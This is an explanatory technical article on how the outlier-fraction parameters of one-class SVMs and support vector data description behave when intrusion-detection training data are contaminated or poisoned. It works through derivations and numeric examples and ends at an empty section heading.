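# Outlier-fraction parameters in one-class SVMs and support vector data description

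## Learning what is normal from data that may contain anomalies

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data look like and flags whatever departs from them. Banks use anomaly detectors on card payments, and network operators use them on traffic, where an anomaly may be a sign of intrusion. One-class support vector machines (one-class SVMs) and support vector data description (SVDD) are closely related methods for building a detector. Both draw a boundary around most of the training data, and both have a parameter, ν (nu) in the one-class SVM and C in SVDD, that controls how much of the training data may fall outside it. The parameter matters because training data often contain some of the anomalies that the detector should catch.

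Network intrusion detection shows why one might train on ordinary data alone. Laskov, Schäfer and Kotenko (2004), in *Intrusion detection in unlabeled data with quarter-sphere Support Vector Machines*, divide the field into misuse detection, which matches traffic against patterns of known attacks, and anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity. Misuse detection is generally more accurate, but it can only detect known attacks. Anomaly detection can, at least in principle, catch new ones, but it produces false alarms at rates that Laskov and his co-authors considered hardly acceptable in practice.

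An ordinary classifier needs examples of both normal network traffic and attacks, but it can't be trained on attacks that haven't happened yet. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, note that when outliers are too few or their distribution is unknown, only the normal class can serve as a basis for the description. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, estimate the region of normal data directly. They argue that estimating the density at every point and flagging low-density regions is more work than necessary, because the detector only has to decide whether a point lies inside or outside the region.

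### Similarity, planes and spheres

A detector works on features, the numbers that describe a connection, such as its duration or the bytes it carried. It compares connections using a kernel, a function that measures how alike two data points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/s²), which gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s.

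Geometrically, the kernel corresponds to a mapping of the data points into another space, called the feature space, which usually has a great many dimensions. The kernel value of two points is the dot product of their images in that space (the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them). The method needs only the kernel values, so there is no need to compute the mapping itself. Under the Gaussian kernel, a point's similarity to itself is always 1, so every image lies at distance 1 from the origin, and the similarity of two points is the cosine of the angle between their images.

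For example, four connections might last 1, 2, 3 and 6 seconds. With a width of 2 seconds, the 1-second and 2-second connections have a similarity of 0.78, while the 2-second and 6-second connections have a similarity of only 0.02. Similarity depends strongly on the width. At half a second, the first pair's similarity would fall to 0.02, and at 20 seconds the second pair's would rise to 0.96.

Now score each connection by its average similarity to the three short ones, and measure how far its image lies from their common centre in feature space:

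| Duration | Average similarity to the three short connections | Distance from their centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 2 seconds | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 seconds | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 6 seconds | 0.04 | 1.30 |

A threshold of 0.70 on the score accepts the short connections and flags the long one. In feature space that threshold is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two. The one-class SVM separates the data from the origin with a hyperplane placed as far from the origin as possible. It uses the origin because a point unlike anything in the training set scores close to zero, which is the origin's own score. Schölkopf and colleagues show that such a hyperplane always exists with the Gaussian kernel, because all the similarities are positive and all the images have the same length.

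SVDD instead fits the smallest sphere that encloses enough of the data. In the example, a sphere of radius 0.60 around the centre accepts and flags exactly the same connections as the hyperplane, because the two methods are equivalent with the Gaussian kernel.

The 6-second connection falls 0.66 short of the threshold. This shortfall is its slack, the amount by which a training point lies outside the boundary (SVDD measures it in squared distance from the centre). For simplicity, the example gives the three short connections equal weight and sets the threshold by hand, whereas a real one-class SVM or SVDD finds the weights and threshold by balancing the tightness of the region against the total slack. Points well inside the boundary get a weight of zero and drop out of the formula, which leaves the points on or outside the boundary as the support vectors.

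### False alarms and misses

A detector's false-alarm rate is the fraction of normal points that it flags, and its miss rate is the fraction of anomalies that it accepts. Tightening the boundary lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Intrusion detection requires a low false-alarm rate. Laskov and colleagues compared detectors only at false-alarm rates between 0 and 0.1 because they considered anything higher unacceptable. Even at 0.1, a network with a million normal connections a day would produce 100,000 false alerts a day.

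Tax and Duin estimate the false-alarm rate from normal data alone by considering what would happen if one training point were left out and the sphere fitted again. If the point was not a support vector, the sphere does not change and still accepts it, but if it was, the sphere can shrink and leave the point outside. The fraction of training points that are support vectors is therefore an estimate of the false-alarm rate, so 10 support vectors among 200 training points suggest a rate of about 5%.

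Normal data alone provides no comparable estimate of the miss rate. As Tax and Duin point out, estimating it requires assumptions about what the anomalies look like, and the approach starts without any. The estimate of the false-alarm rate also depends on the training points being normal. If some of them are attacks, a detector that correctly leaves them outside will appear to have a higher false-alarm rate than it does.

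### Why clean training data are scarce

Network traffic is unlabeled. Checking by hand that a training set contains no attacks is extremely tedious, and Laskov and colleagues say it is infeasible for a large sample. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues call most realistic data sets dirty, meaning that large traffic records contain rare items and artifacts of misconfigured machines as well as attacks.

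An anomaly in the training data can make the detector accept similar anomalies later. Suppose that the 6-second connection in the example was an attack that nobody noticed, and that the detector has to accept everything in its training set. The average now includes all four connections, and the threshold has to drop to 0.28 to accept the 6-second connection. A new connection of 5 seconds, which scored 0.16 against a threshold of 0.70 before, now scores 0.32 and passes. Cretu and her co-authors describe the same effect in real systems, where an attack in the training data prevents the detector from recognising later instances of that attack or close variants of it.

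A smaller training set is easier to check for attacks, but normal traffic is varied, and a detector trained on too little of it raises alarms over harmless activity that was absent from the training data. A longer record covers more of the variety but is also more likely to contain an attack.

Carefully cleaning the training data once is not enough, because normal behaviour changes. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, observe that most applications have to keep updating their model of normality, and that a detector that retains all its past data adjusts poorly to change. Each update adds new points that nobody has verified. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, set out to protect an intrusion detector with this problem. It is a one-class SVM that monitors system calls, the requests that a running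 program makes to the Linux kernel. The initial training data for such detectors come from open datasets, which outsiders may be able to tamper with, and periodic retraining gives them further chances to do so.

The proportion of anomalies varies widely between data sets. In KDDCup 1999, a set of connection records long used to test intrusion detectors, about 75% of the connections are anomalies. Earlier studies had assumed that anomalies are rare and reduced them to between 1% and 1.5% of the data. Laskov and colleagues also thinned out the anomalies to keep their results comparable. They were uneasy about the assumption, with good reason, because a denial-of-service attack floods its target with a large number of connections.

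### Naming a fraction to distrust

Both methods address this with a soft boundary, which training points can cross for a penalty. In the example, if the detector may leave one connection in four outside, the threshold can rise from 0.28 to 0.54, the score of the 1-second connection. The detector then flags the suspicious 5-second connection again, since it scores 0.32. The user has to choose how many training connections to distrust but doesn't have to identify which of the four was the attack.

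In 1963, Vapnik and Lerner proposed separating unlabelled data from the origin with a hyperplane, but their version could not handle outliers. Schölkopf and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the idea went unused for more than three decades. They wrote that their parameter ν gave them "a direct handle on the fraction of outliers". Their method starts from the number of points that should be inside a region and then looks for a region to match, whereas the usual procedure takes a region and counts the points inside it.

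They tried it on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, which are known to include badly cut and mislabelled images. They added each digit's label to its features, so that a wrong label could make an image an outlier, and looked at the 20 worst outliers. Most were hard to read, atypical or plainly mislabelled. This is encouraging evidence that the points left outside the boundary tend to be real anomalies, at least when the errors are accidental. They did not count how many bad digits stayed inside.

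Tax and Duin thought the exact value of their version of the parameter was not very crucial in practice, though the data they showed were 20 artificial points. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, lists the expected outlier ratio among the things that operators of a real network may have to provide, along with recent, sanitised training data. An operator who could supply the clean data would need the ratio much less.

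### Accident and attack

Contamination means anomalies in the training data that are treated as normal, whatever their source. Examples are an old worm infection and a mislabelled digit. Poisoning is contamination that an attacker adds to change what the detector learns.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) note in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually cannot access the training database directly but can often supply new data that becomes part of the training set. Their example is malware samples collected through public repositories and honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to be attacked.

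A single point is often not enough to identify which kind of contamination it is. In one strategy that Zhang and colleagues test, the attacker plants the malicious samples closest to the existing boundary. They note that such samples also appear without an attacker, through wrong labels or the detector's own errors when it retrains. The pattern over time can be more informative. Cretu and colleagues expect an ordinary attack to appear as a few packets within a short stretch of a long record, as when a worm breaks out and administrators then patch the infected machines. They accept that this expectation fails for persistent or targeted attacks.

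For someone choosing ν, I think the practical difference between accidental and deliberate contamination is that an attacker may adapt to the setting. The rate of accidental contamination may be unknown, but it does not depend on ν. An attacker who learns that the detector can leave 5% of its training data outside the boundary may be able to plant 6%, and can also choose where to put the points.

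### What an attacker wants and what he knows

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) presents a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems that later work still uses. Its categories include integrity attacks, which aim to cause more misses, and availability attacks, which aim to cause more false alarms.

In an integrity attack on an intrusion detector, the attacker usually has a particular exploit, the target anomaly, and wants the detector to accept it. Kloft and Laskov define poisoning this way for a detector that, like the example above, measures distance from the average of the data. An availability attack needs no exploit and makes the detector flag normal activity until the operators stop reading the alerts or switch it off.

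Published experiments do not always distinguish these aims. Biggio and colleagues attack a two-class SVM, which learns from labelled examples of both classes, and try to raise its overall error. Zhang and colleagues attack a one-class SVM, but they report accuracy on a test set that is half normal and half malicious. A detector that accepts everything and one that flags everything would both score 0.5 on such a test, although the two failures would affect an operator very differently.

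Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows and can do. Kloft and Laskov assume he knows the algorithm and all the training data but can only add points, not alter existing ones. This fits an attacker who can read traffic bound for a host and send his own, but has no write access to the machine. Biggio and colleagues make a similar assumption and concede that full knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic. A real attacker could collect a surrogate set from the same source and use it to plan the attack. They defend assuming full knowledge as a worst case, which is the sensible case for a defender to plan around.

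Even a knowledgeable attacker has to send real connections or run real programs, and has no practical way to place a point directly in feature space. The number of points he can add is also limited. Zhang and colleagues let him plant between 0.05 and 0.2 malicious samples for every benign one. Since ν refers to the whole training set, including the planted points, the malicious fractions to compare with it are about 4.8% and 16.7%.

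## What the outlier-fraction parameter controls

The parameter ν limits the fraction of training points that a one-class SVM may leave outside its boundary. The detector can leave out fewer points than ν allows, and the points it leaves out need not be the anomalies. Both possibilities follow from the method's optimisation problem.

### The one-class SVM as an optimisation problem

A one-class SVM gives each point x a score, w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the point's image in feature space and w is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane. It flags x if the score falls below a threshold ρ. Schölkopf and colleagues find w, ρ and the slack ξᵢ of each of the N training points by solving this problem:

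minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point.

The term −ρ favors a high threshold, which keeps the accepted region small. The slack term penalizes each training point that scores below the threshold, in proportion to the shortfall. The ½‖w‖² term is needed because doubling w doubles every score, so the threshold could otherwise be raised just by scaling up w. ν appears only in the weight on the slack term. With 1,000 training points, a unit of slack adds 0.1 to the objective at ν = 0.01 but only 0.01 at ν = 0.1.

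The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let αᵢ ≥ 0 belong to the constraint on a point's score and βᵢ ≥ 0 to the requirement that its slack is not negative. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to every variable is zero. For w this gives w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), for ρ it gives Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, and for each slack it gives αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νN). Since βᵢ cannot be negative, αᵢ cannot exceed 1/(νN). Substituting all this back leaves a problem in the αᵢ alone, known as the dual:

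minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νN) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

The score of a new point x is Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), its average similarity to the training points xᵢ, weighted by αᵢ.

The vector w is a weighted average of the training points' images in feature space, and solving the dual finds the average closest to the origin. Without a cap, a few unusual points could receive nearly all the weight. Capping each point's weight at 1/(νN) spreads the total over at least νN points.

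### Why ν bounds two fractions

Schölkopf and colleagues prove that ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. The proof uses only the cap on each weight and the fact that the weights sum to 1.

A point outside the boundary has positive slack, so its constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0 is not tight and the constraint's multiplier βᵢ is zero at the optimum. The point therefore has the maximum weight, αᵢ = 1/(νN). Because the weights sum to 1, at most νN points can lie outside the boundary. At least νN points must be support vectors, which are the points with non-zero weight, because no point can have a weight above 1/(νN).

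With 200 training points and ν = 0.05, for example, the cap on each point's dual coefficient is 0.1. At most 10 points can lie outside the boundary, and at least 10 must be support vectors.

Considering a small change in the threshold ρ leads to the same result. A small increase in ρ lowers the objective by the same amount, but each point outside the boundary adds back 1/(νN) of that amount in slack. Lowering ρ therefore reduces the objective if more than νN points are outside, and raising ρ reduces it if fewer than νN points are outside or on the boundary. As a result, the optimal threshold is around the νN-th lowest score in the training set.

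The proposition assumes that ρ is not zero, which excludes the degenerate case where the images surround the origin and no hyperplane can separate them from it. This case never arises with the Gaussian kernel.

The gap between the two fractions consists of points that lie exactly on the boundary, which are support vectors without being outliers. Schölkopf and colleagues show that this gap closes, and both fractions converge to ν with probability 1 as the training set grows, under three conditions:

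- The training points are independent draws from one distribution.
- The distribution has no discrete components, meaning that no single value has a positive probability.
- The kernel is analytic (a very smooth function, as the Gaussian is) and not constant.

Intrusion data can easily violate the first two conditions. Many connection records are identical, especially during a flood of traffic, and an attacker who chooses points based on the existing data is not drawing them independently. The two bounds still hold because their proof makes no assumption about where the data came from, so even a poisoned training set has at most νN points outside the boundary.

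The bounds also hold when the training data contain no anomalies. If a large, clean training set meets the conditions, a detector with ν = 0.05 still leaves about 5% of it outside the boundary. On a network with a million normal connections a day, similar to those in the training set, this would mean about 50,000 false alerts a day. ν is therefore closer to a false-alarm rate that the user accepts than to an estimate of contamination, although users often set it with contamination in mind.

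### How the bounds work out on real data

*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, the technical report on the method by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, gives the fractions of outliers and support vectors for the postal digits. The training set had 2,007 images, so ν = 0.05 allowed about 100 of them to be outside the boundary. About 28 (1.4%) were outside and about 213 (10.6%) were support vectors, so about 185 must have been exactly on the boundary. At ν = 0.5, the detector left about 951 images (47.4%) outside, of the 1,003 allowed.

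So the fraction of points the detector rejected was 95% of the limit at the high setting but only 28% of the limit at the low one, and an operator worried about false alarms would choose a low setting. The 20 worst outliers that Schölkopf and colleagues inspected also came from a run at ν = 0.05, and they were most of the points the detector rejected. For the same run, Tax and Duin's estimate of the false-alarm rate, the fraction of support vectors, would be 10.6%, or about twice ν. Someone who expects the detector to flag 5% of points at ν = 0.05 could therefore be wrong in either direction.

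The guarantee is weaker for new data. Assuming that new points come from the same distribution as the training data, Schölkopf and colleagues bound the probability that a new point falls outside the region by more than a certain margin. The bound shrinks as the training set grows, and rises with the total slack and the richness of the set of functions the method could fit. Because the bound applies only beyond a margin, they conclude that a detector meant for new data should use a threshold somewhat below ρ, though they considered it premature to recommend how far below. ν does not appear in the bound as a limit on the false-alarm rate.

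The one-class SVM reduces to a simpler method at each end of ν's range. As ν approaches 0, the cap on the weights disappears and the boundary becomes hard. For a finite training set, this happens as soon as νN drops below 1, because less than one training point is then allowed outside the boundary. With 50 training points, for example, ν = 0.01 allows none outside. As ν approaches 1, every weight approaches 1/N, and a point's score becomes its plain average similarity to all the training data. With a suitably scaled kernel, this is a Parzen windows estimator, which estimates a density by placing a small bump on each data point and adding them up.

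The time needed to score a new point also depends on ν. Scoring takes one kernel evaluation per support vector, and a model trained on N points has at least νN support vectors. At ν = 0.05, a detector trained on a million network connections needs at least 50,000 kernel evaluations to score each new one.

### SVDD and the usable range of C

SVDD looks for a sphere with centre a and radius R:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

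subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point.

The SVDD dual maximises Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), with weights αᵢ between 0 and C that sum to 1. The centre of the sphere is the weighted average of the images, a = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Each outlier has weight C, so at most 1/C points can be outliers. Tax and Duin therefore set C = 1/(N × expected outlier fraction), which is C = 1/(νN) with ν as the expected fraction.

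If k(x, x) is the same for every point, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, the first sum in the SVDD dual is a constant. The remaining terms form the dual of the one-class SVM, so both methods give the same weights. The squared distance from the centre then equals a constant minus twice the score, so a limit on the distance is equivalent to a threshold on the score. With a linear kernel, which is the dot product of two points, k(x, x) varies from point to point and the methods can give very different results.

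C is easier to get wrong than ν because the fraction of points it allows outside the boundary depends on the size of the training set. C = 0.1 allows up to ten points outside, which is 10% of a training set of 100 but 0.01% of one of 100,000. If a detector is retrained on a growing dataset with C fixed, the fraction it allows outside will steadily shrink.

In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin worked out how SVDD behaves across the whole range of C, partly because users of their SVDD software had problems with values below 1/N. The usual dual has no solution at these values, because N weights of less than 1/N each cannot add up to the required 1. The original problem still has a solution, but it is useless.

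For any C above 1, the problem is equivalent to finding the smallest sphere that encloses every training point. If one point is outside, increasing R² by a small amount adds that amount to the objective but reduces the slack penalty by C times as much, so the sphere grows until it encloses every point. Values of 2, 10 and 1,000 therefore all produce the same hard boundary. In two-class SVMs, by contrast, the value of C beyond which the solution stops changing depends on the data.

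When C is below 1/N, shrinking the sphere always lowers the objective, because the reduction in R² exceeds the added penalty even if all N points lie outside. The radius therefore drops to zero, the centre becomes the plain mean of the images, and the detector flags everything that doesn't coincide exactly with that mean. At C = 1/N, a radius of zero is one of the optimal solutions. The useful range of C thus runs from just above 1/N to 1, which corresponds to ν from just under 1 down to 1/N.

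Chang and colleagues also show that the centre is always unique but the radius may not be. If at least one weight lies strictly between 0 and C, the point with that weight is on the boundary and determines the radius. If every weight is exactly 0 or C, any squared radius within a certain interval is optimal, and they suggest using the midpoint. Whether the points at the edge of the interval pass or fail depends on the radius chosen.

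### One outlier and a sphere

A small example shows how much one outlier can distort the fit even when the outlier-fraction parameter allows for it. The training set has ten points on a line, nine at the integers from 0 to 8 and one at 100. The model is SVDD with a linear kernel, so the sphere is an interval around a centre. Where the radius is not unique, the example uses the middle of the possible values.

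| ν | Centre | Accepted range | Training points outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 to 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.5 to 99.5 | 0 and 100 |
| 0.4 | 25.75 | 2.5 to 49.0 | 0, 1, 2 and 100 |
| 0.9 | 14.2 | 7.5 to 21.0 | 0 to 7, and 100 |

At ν = 0.1 the budget is one point, which equals the number of outliers, but the interval still includes the outlier. At ν = 0.2 each weight is at most 0.5. The solution puts 0.5 on each of the two extreme points, 0 and 100, so the centre stays at 50. The detector narrowly rejects both the outlier and the ordinary point at 0, and accepts nearly everything between them. With the largest optimal radius instead of the middle one, it would accept all ten points.

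At ν = 0.4 the cap on each point's weight drops to 0.25, and the points at 0, 1, 2 and 100 all reach it. The detector now clearly rejects the outlier at 100, but it also rejects the ordinary points at 0, 1 and 2, which make up three quarters of the points ν allows it to reject. About nine tenths of the accepted range is empty, and the detector would accept a new point at 40.

Raising ν further does not solve the problem. At ν = 0.9 the detector rejects eight of the nine ordinary points and still accepts a new point at 20. Even at ν = 1, where the centre is the plain mean, the centre is 13.6, well outside the range of the ordinary points. The outlier's distance also matters. If the outlier were at 1,000 instead of 100, the centre at ν = 0.4 would be 250.75 and the detector would accept anything from 2.5 to 499.

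The one-class SVM fails differently on the same data. With a linear kernel and ν = 0.4, it puts weights of 0.25 on 0, 1, 2 and 3, the points nearest the origin, and draws the boundary between 3 and 4. It flags those four ordinary points and accepts the outlier, which has the highest score. The documentation of ELKI, an open-source data-mining toolkit, warns that the method treats the origin as the only counterexample and detects outliers only when they are close to it in kernel space, and describes results as "rather mixed".

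### The average of the worst scores

As the example shows, a detector with an outlier budget still uses the most extreme points when it fits the boundary. Trimming would set those points aside and fit the boundary to the rest. Rewriting the objective explains why the two differ.

Fix w and consider the scores of the training points. As shown above, the best threshold is the νN-th lowest score. With ρ at that value, the expression ρ − (1/(νN)) Σᵢ ξᵢ equals the average of the νN lowest scores, because each slack is exactly the difference between ρ and the score of a point below it. (If νN is not a whole number, the last point counts only in part.) The one-class SVM therefore solves this problem:

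maximise (average score of the worst-scoring fraction ν) − ½‖w‖².

The method gives the worst-scoring points, those outside the boundary, the maximum weight any point can have. The budget limits each outlier's influence but does not eliminate it.

For SVDD, the same steps show that the centre minimises the average squared distance to the νN points farthest from it. In the example at ν = 0.4, the four farthest points are 0, 1, 2 and 100. The centre is their mean, 25.75, so its eccentric position follows from the objective.

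In finance, a portfolio's value-at-risk at the 95% level is the level that its losses exceed only 5% of the time, and its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in those worst 5% of cases. Gotoh and Takeda (2004), in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, built a two-class classifier by minimising the CVaR of the distances from the data points to a hyperplane. They proved that, for some parameter settings, it was equivalent to the ν-SVM, the two-class relative of the one-class SVM.

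Takeda and Sugiyama (2008), in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, prove the equivalence for an extended ν-SVM that allows any ν between 0 and 1. The extended method minimises the CVaR of the errors at level 1 − ν, which is the mean error over a set of bad training samples, whereas a hard-margin SVM minimises the error of the single worst sample. They conclude that the extended method is less sensitive to one outlier than a hard margin. That is true, but it is a modest claim, because a hard margin is as sensitive to one outlier as possible. They also prove bounds on the classifier's error rate that justify minimising CVaR, assuming all samples come independently from one distribution.

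Gasteratos, Jacquier and colleagues (2025) set out the derivation for the one-class SVM in *Novelty detection on path space* and credit the result to Tsyurmasto and his co-authors. They start from the CVaR of a loss plus ½‖w‖² and reach the one-class SVM's problem by changing the signs of w and the threshold. Their ν is one minus the confidence level, so ν = 0.05 corresponds to CVaR at 95%. Norton, Mafusalov and Uryasev (2017) restate the two-class result using another name for CVaR, the superquantile.

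The financial literature also suggests why CVaR is a problem when the data contain anomalies. A bank has good reason to care how large its worst losses are, because it has to pay them, but the worst scores in a contaminated training set may belong to points that should not affect the model at all. Takeda, Fujiwara and Kanamori (2014) describe CVaR as very sensitive to a few outliers in the tail, and propose a classifier that minimises a measure between CVaR and value-at-risk. Value-at-risk depends only on where the tail begins, so making an extreme point more extreme does not change it. *Value-at-risk support vector machine* (Tsyurmasto and colleagues, 2014) uses it to discard a set percentage of extreme samples, and reports that the resulting classifier did better than the ν-SVM on new data when the data sets contained outliers. Many users probably think ν already trims outliers in this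 way. The robust variants with bounded losses serve a similar purpose.

### Bounded pull with the Gaussian kernel

The problem is usually less severe in practice than it is with the linear kernel. With the Gaussian kernel, any two images in feature space are less than √2 apart, however far apart the data points are. An outlier can add no more than its own weight, which is at most 1/(νN), to the score of any other point, and it adds almost nothing to the scores of distant points.

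With a kernel width of 8 on the same ten points, the outlier's similarity to all the others is practically zero, so moving it from 100 to 1,000 does not change how the detector treats the rest. At ν = 0.4 the detector accepts points from 1 to 7 and flags 0, 8 and 100. It also flags a new point at 40, which the sphere with the linear kernel accepted. The four lowest training scores are 0.25 for the outlier, 0.52 for the points at 0 and 8, and 0.56 for the points at 1 and 7, which tie for fourth place. The method trades off the average of these four scores, 0.46, against ½‖w‖². The outlier still has a quarter of the total weight, but it no longer stretches the region towards itself.

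The detector can accept an outlier even when the outlier's pull is bounded. At ν = 0.2 it may leave up to two points outside, but it leaves none. It gives a weight of 0.41 to the outlier and 0.30 to each of the points at 0 and 8, which puts all three exactly on the boundary. The accepted region is the interval from 0 to 8 plus an isolated spot at 100. If the outlier was an attack, the detector would accept an exact repeat of it but reject a variant at 95.

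The same happens at ν = 0.1, the true contamination rate in this data set. Because a point is perfectly similar to itself, the outlier gets enough weight to support its own acceptance. The detector rejects it only when the cap falls below 0.41, which requires a ν of about 0.25. From there to just under 0.3, it flags the outlier and accepts all nine ordinary points, as desired. The mismatch is usually less extreme with more than ten points, but the digit experiment shows that even with 2,007 points, a detector can reject fewer than half as many as ν allows. Matching ν to the contamination rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will reject the anomalies, which is a problem for any method of choosing ν.

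The kernel width matters as much as ν here. At a width of 0.5, even neighbouring points in the example have a similarity of only 0.02, so every point looks about as unusual as the outlier. All ten points lie on the boundary, and the detector flags none of them, even at ν = 0.4.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate a related effect with points in a square. A few additional points in one corner had almost no influence on the boundary at ν = 0.5, but did affect it at ν = 0.1. The corner points also affected the boundary when ν was kept at 0.5 and the width parameter was reduced from 0.5 to 0.1. A user who tunes ν while the width is badly wrong may see little effect, or may attribute a change to the wrong parameter.

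### What the resistance proposition covers

Schölkopf and colleagues prove one result about robustness directly, which is that "local movements of outliers parallel to w do not change the hyperplane". This property, sometimes called resistance, provides very little protection against outliers.

The proof again relies on the cap on the weights. A point outside the boundary has the maximum weight, and it keeps this weight if it moves slightly and stays outside. Suppose its image moves by δw, a small step along w. Since w is the weighted average of the images, it changes by αδw, where α is the point's weight. This changes the length of w slightly but not its direction. The scores of all the other points and the threshold change by the same factor, so the boundary stays where it was.

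The linear one-class SVM from the example flagged the point at 1, which had a weight of 0.25. If that point moves to 1.5, w grows from 1.5 to 1.625, but the boundary stays between 3 and 4. A point on a line can't move in any other direction, but in two or more dimensions a flagged point can also move at a right angle to w. With a weight of 0.25, a move of 2 units in that direction gives w a component of 0.5 in the same direction and tilts the hyperplane, and the other weights may then change.

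With the Gaussian kernel, the proposition doesn't apply to any real movement of a data point. It concerns movements in feature space, where every image lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. A straight line crosses a sphere at two points at most, so a small step parallel to w takes the image off the sphere, to a place that doesn't correspond to any data point. Changing a connection's duration or size moves its image along the sphere, and the proposition doesn't cover how that affects the boundary.

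The proposition also does not cover adding a point. A new outlier takes up to 1/(νN) of the total weight from the points that had it before, which can change the direction of w. An attacker who adds training data therefore gains this influence before moving the point at all. The attacker can also add points inside the boundary, where their weight may be zero. The proposition does not apply to these points because it covers only outliers.

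## Setting the parameter when the contamination rate is unknown

Users often treat ν, the contamination rate and the false-alarm rate they want in operation as the same number. The contamination rate is the fraction of training points that are outliers, which users seldom know. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of future normal points that the model flags, and the right target depends on how many alerts the staff can investigate.

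A simple count links them. Suppose that a fraction ε of the training data are anomalies, and that the detector accepts a fraction m of these anomalies and rejects a fraction f of the normal points. The share of the training data outside the boundary is then

ε(1 − m) + (1 − ε)f

and ν is an upper limit on this sum. The sum doesn't reveal how it divides between anomalies and normal points. With ε = 0.02, a detector that leaves 2% of the data outside may have rejected every anomaly and no normal points, or no anomalies and about 2% of the normal points.

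Take 1,000 training points, of which 20 are anomalies:

| ν | Most points outside | Fewest anomalies accepted | Normal points outside if all anomalies are outside and the budget is used up | Most weight the anomalies can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | impossible | 100% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20% |

Suppose a training set of 1,000 points contains 20 anomalies. At ν = 0.01 the detector accepts at least ten of them, whatever the kernel. At ν = 0.02 it can reject all 20 only if it rejects no normal points. At ν = 0.10 it can reject all 20 and up to 80 normal points, or 8.2% of the normal data. At that rate, a network with a million normal connections a day would produce about 82,000 false alerts daily. The detector may reject fewer normal points, because ν is only an upper bound on the fraction rejected. But it must have at least 100 support vectors,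 so at least 80 normal points lie on or outside the boundary.

In a training set of 1,000 points with 20 anomalies, someone who wants all the anomalies outside the boundary and can tolerate false alarms on 1% of normal points needs to allow about 30 points outside, or ν = 0.03. Neither the contamination rate nor the tolerable false-alarm rate is large enough alone, because ν has to cover both the anomalies and the false alarms.

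The last column of the table follows from the cap of 1/(νN) on each point's weight. A low ν should produce few false alarms, but it also raises this cap, so a handful of anomalies can determine the boundary.

### Guesses and labels

The simplest approach is to guess the contamination rate from experience and set ν somewhat above it. This assumes that the rate has not changed and that the anomalies get the lowest scores. If the guess is too high, staff notice when they investigate alerts and find normal activity. A guess that is too low is harder to notice, because the detector raises few alerts, just as a good detector would on a network with few anomalies.

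Trying several values at least shows how much the results depend on the guess. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) does this with Isolation Forest, a detector that separates points by random splits and also needs a contamination rate in advance. The app labels were suspect, so they could not be used to justify a single rate, and the study reports results over a full range of values. With a one-class SVM, a user can refit at ν = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 and see which points switch between inlier and outlier. If the detector flags a point at every setting, that result doesn't depend on which of these values the user picks.

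An analyst can estimate the contamination rate by checking a random sample of the training data by hand, though the estimate is rough when anomalies are rare. If the analyst checks 200 network connections and finds four attacks, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%.

A labelled validation set, containing both normal points and anomalies, lets the user compare values of ν directly. Many published results depend on one. *DQS* (2025), a study of how to set thresholds with few labels, notes that many methods described as unsupervised use labelled data to choose their threshold, which technically makes them supervised. Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, compared nine detectors on machine-monitoring data and used labels to tune their settings. Even with this tuning, the one-class SVM ranked fifth on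 average across the three datasets with labelled anomalies, and it would probably perform worse without labels.

Validation assumes that future anomalies resemble the labelled ones. The validation score doesn't measure how well a detector catches new kinds of attack, because the validation set contains no examples of them. The score is also imprecise when the set contains few anomalies. A detector that catches all 20 labelled attacks may still miss up to about 14% of attacks of the same kind, at 95% confidence.

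### Aiming at a false-alarm rate

A user who doesn't know how many anomalies the data contain may still know how many alerts they can tolerate. *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* (Tax and Duin, 2001) describes a user who is satisfied with a 5% false-alarm rate. That user can adjust ν or the kernel width until 5% of the training points are support vectors, since this fraction estimates the false-alarm rate.

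Anomalies in the training data inflate this estimate. If 2% of the points are anomalies and the detector rejects them all, the real false-alarm rate is nearer 3%, and the overestimate is harmless. But with a target of 1%, at most ten of the 1,000 points can be support vectors, so at most ten can lie outside the boundary, and the detector accepts at least half of the 20 anomalies. The operator sees an alert rate at or below the target and has no reason to suspect a problem.

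### Moving the threshold after fitting

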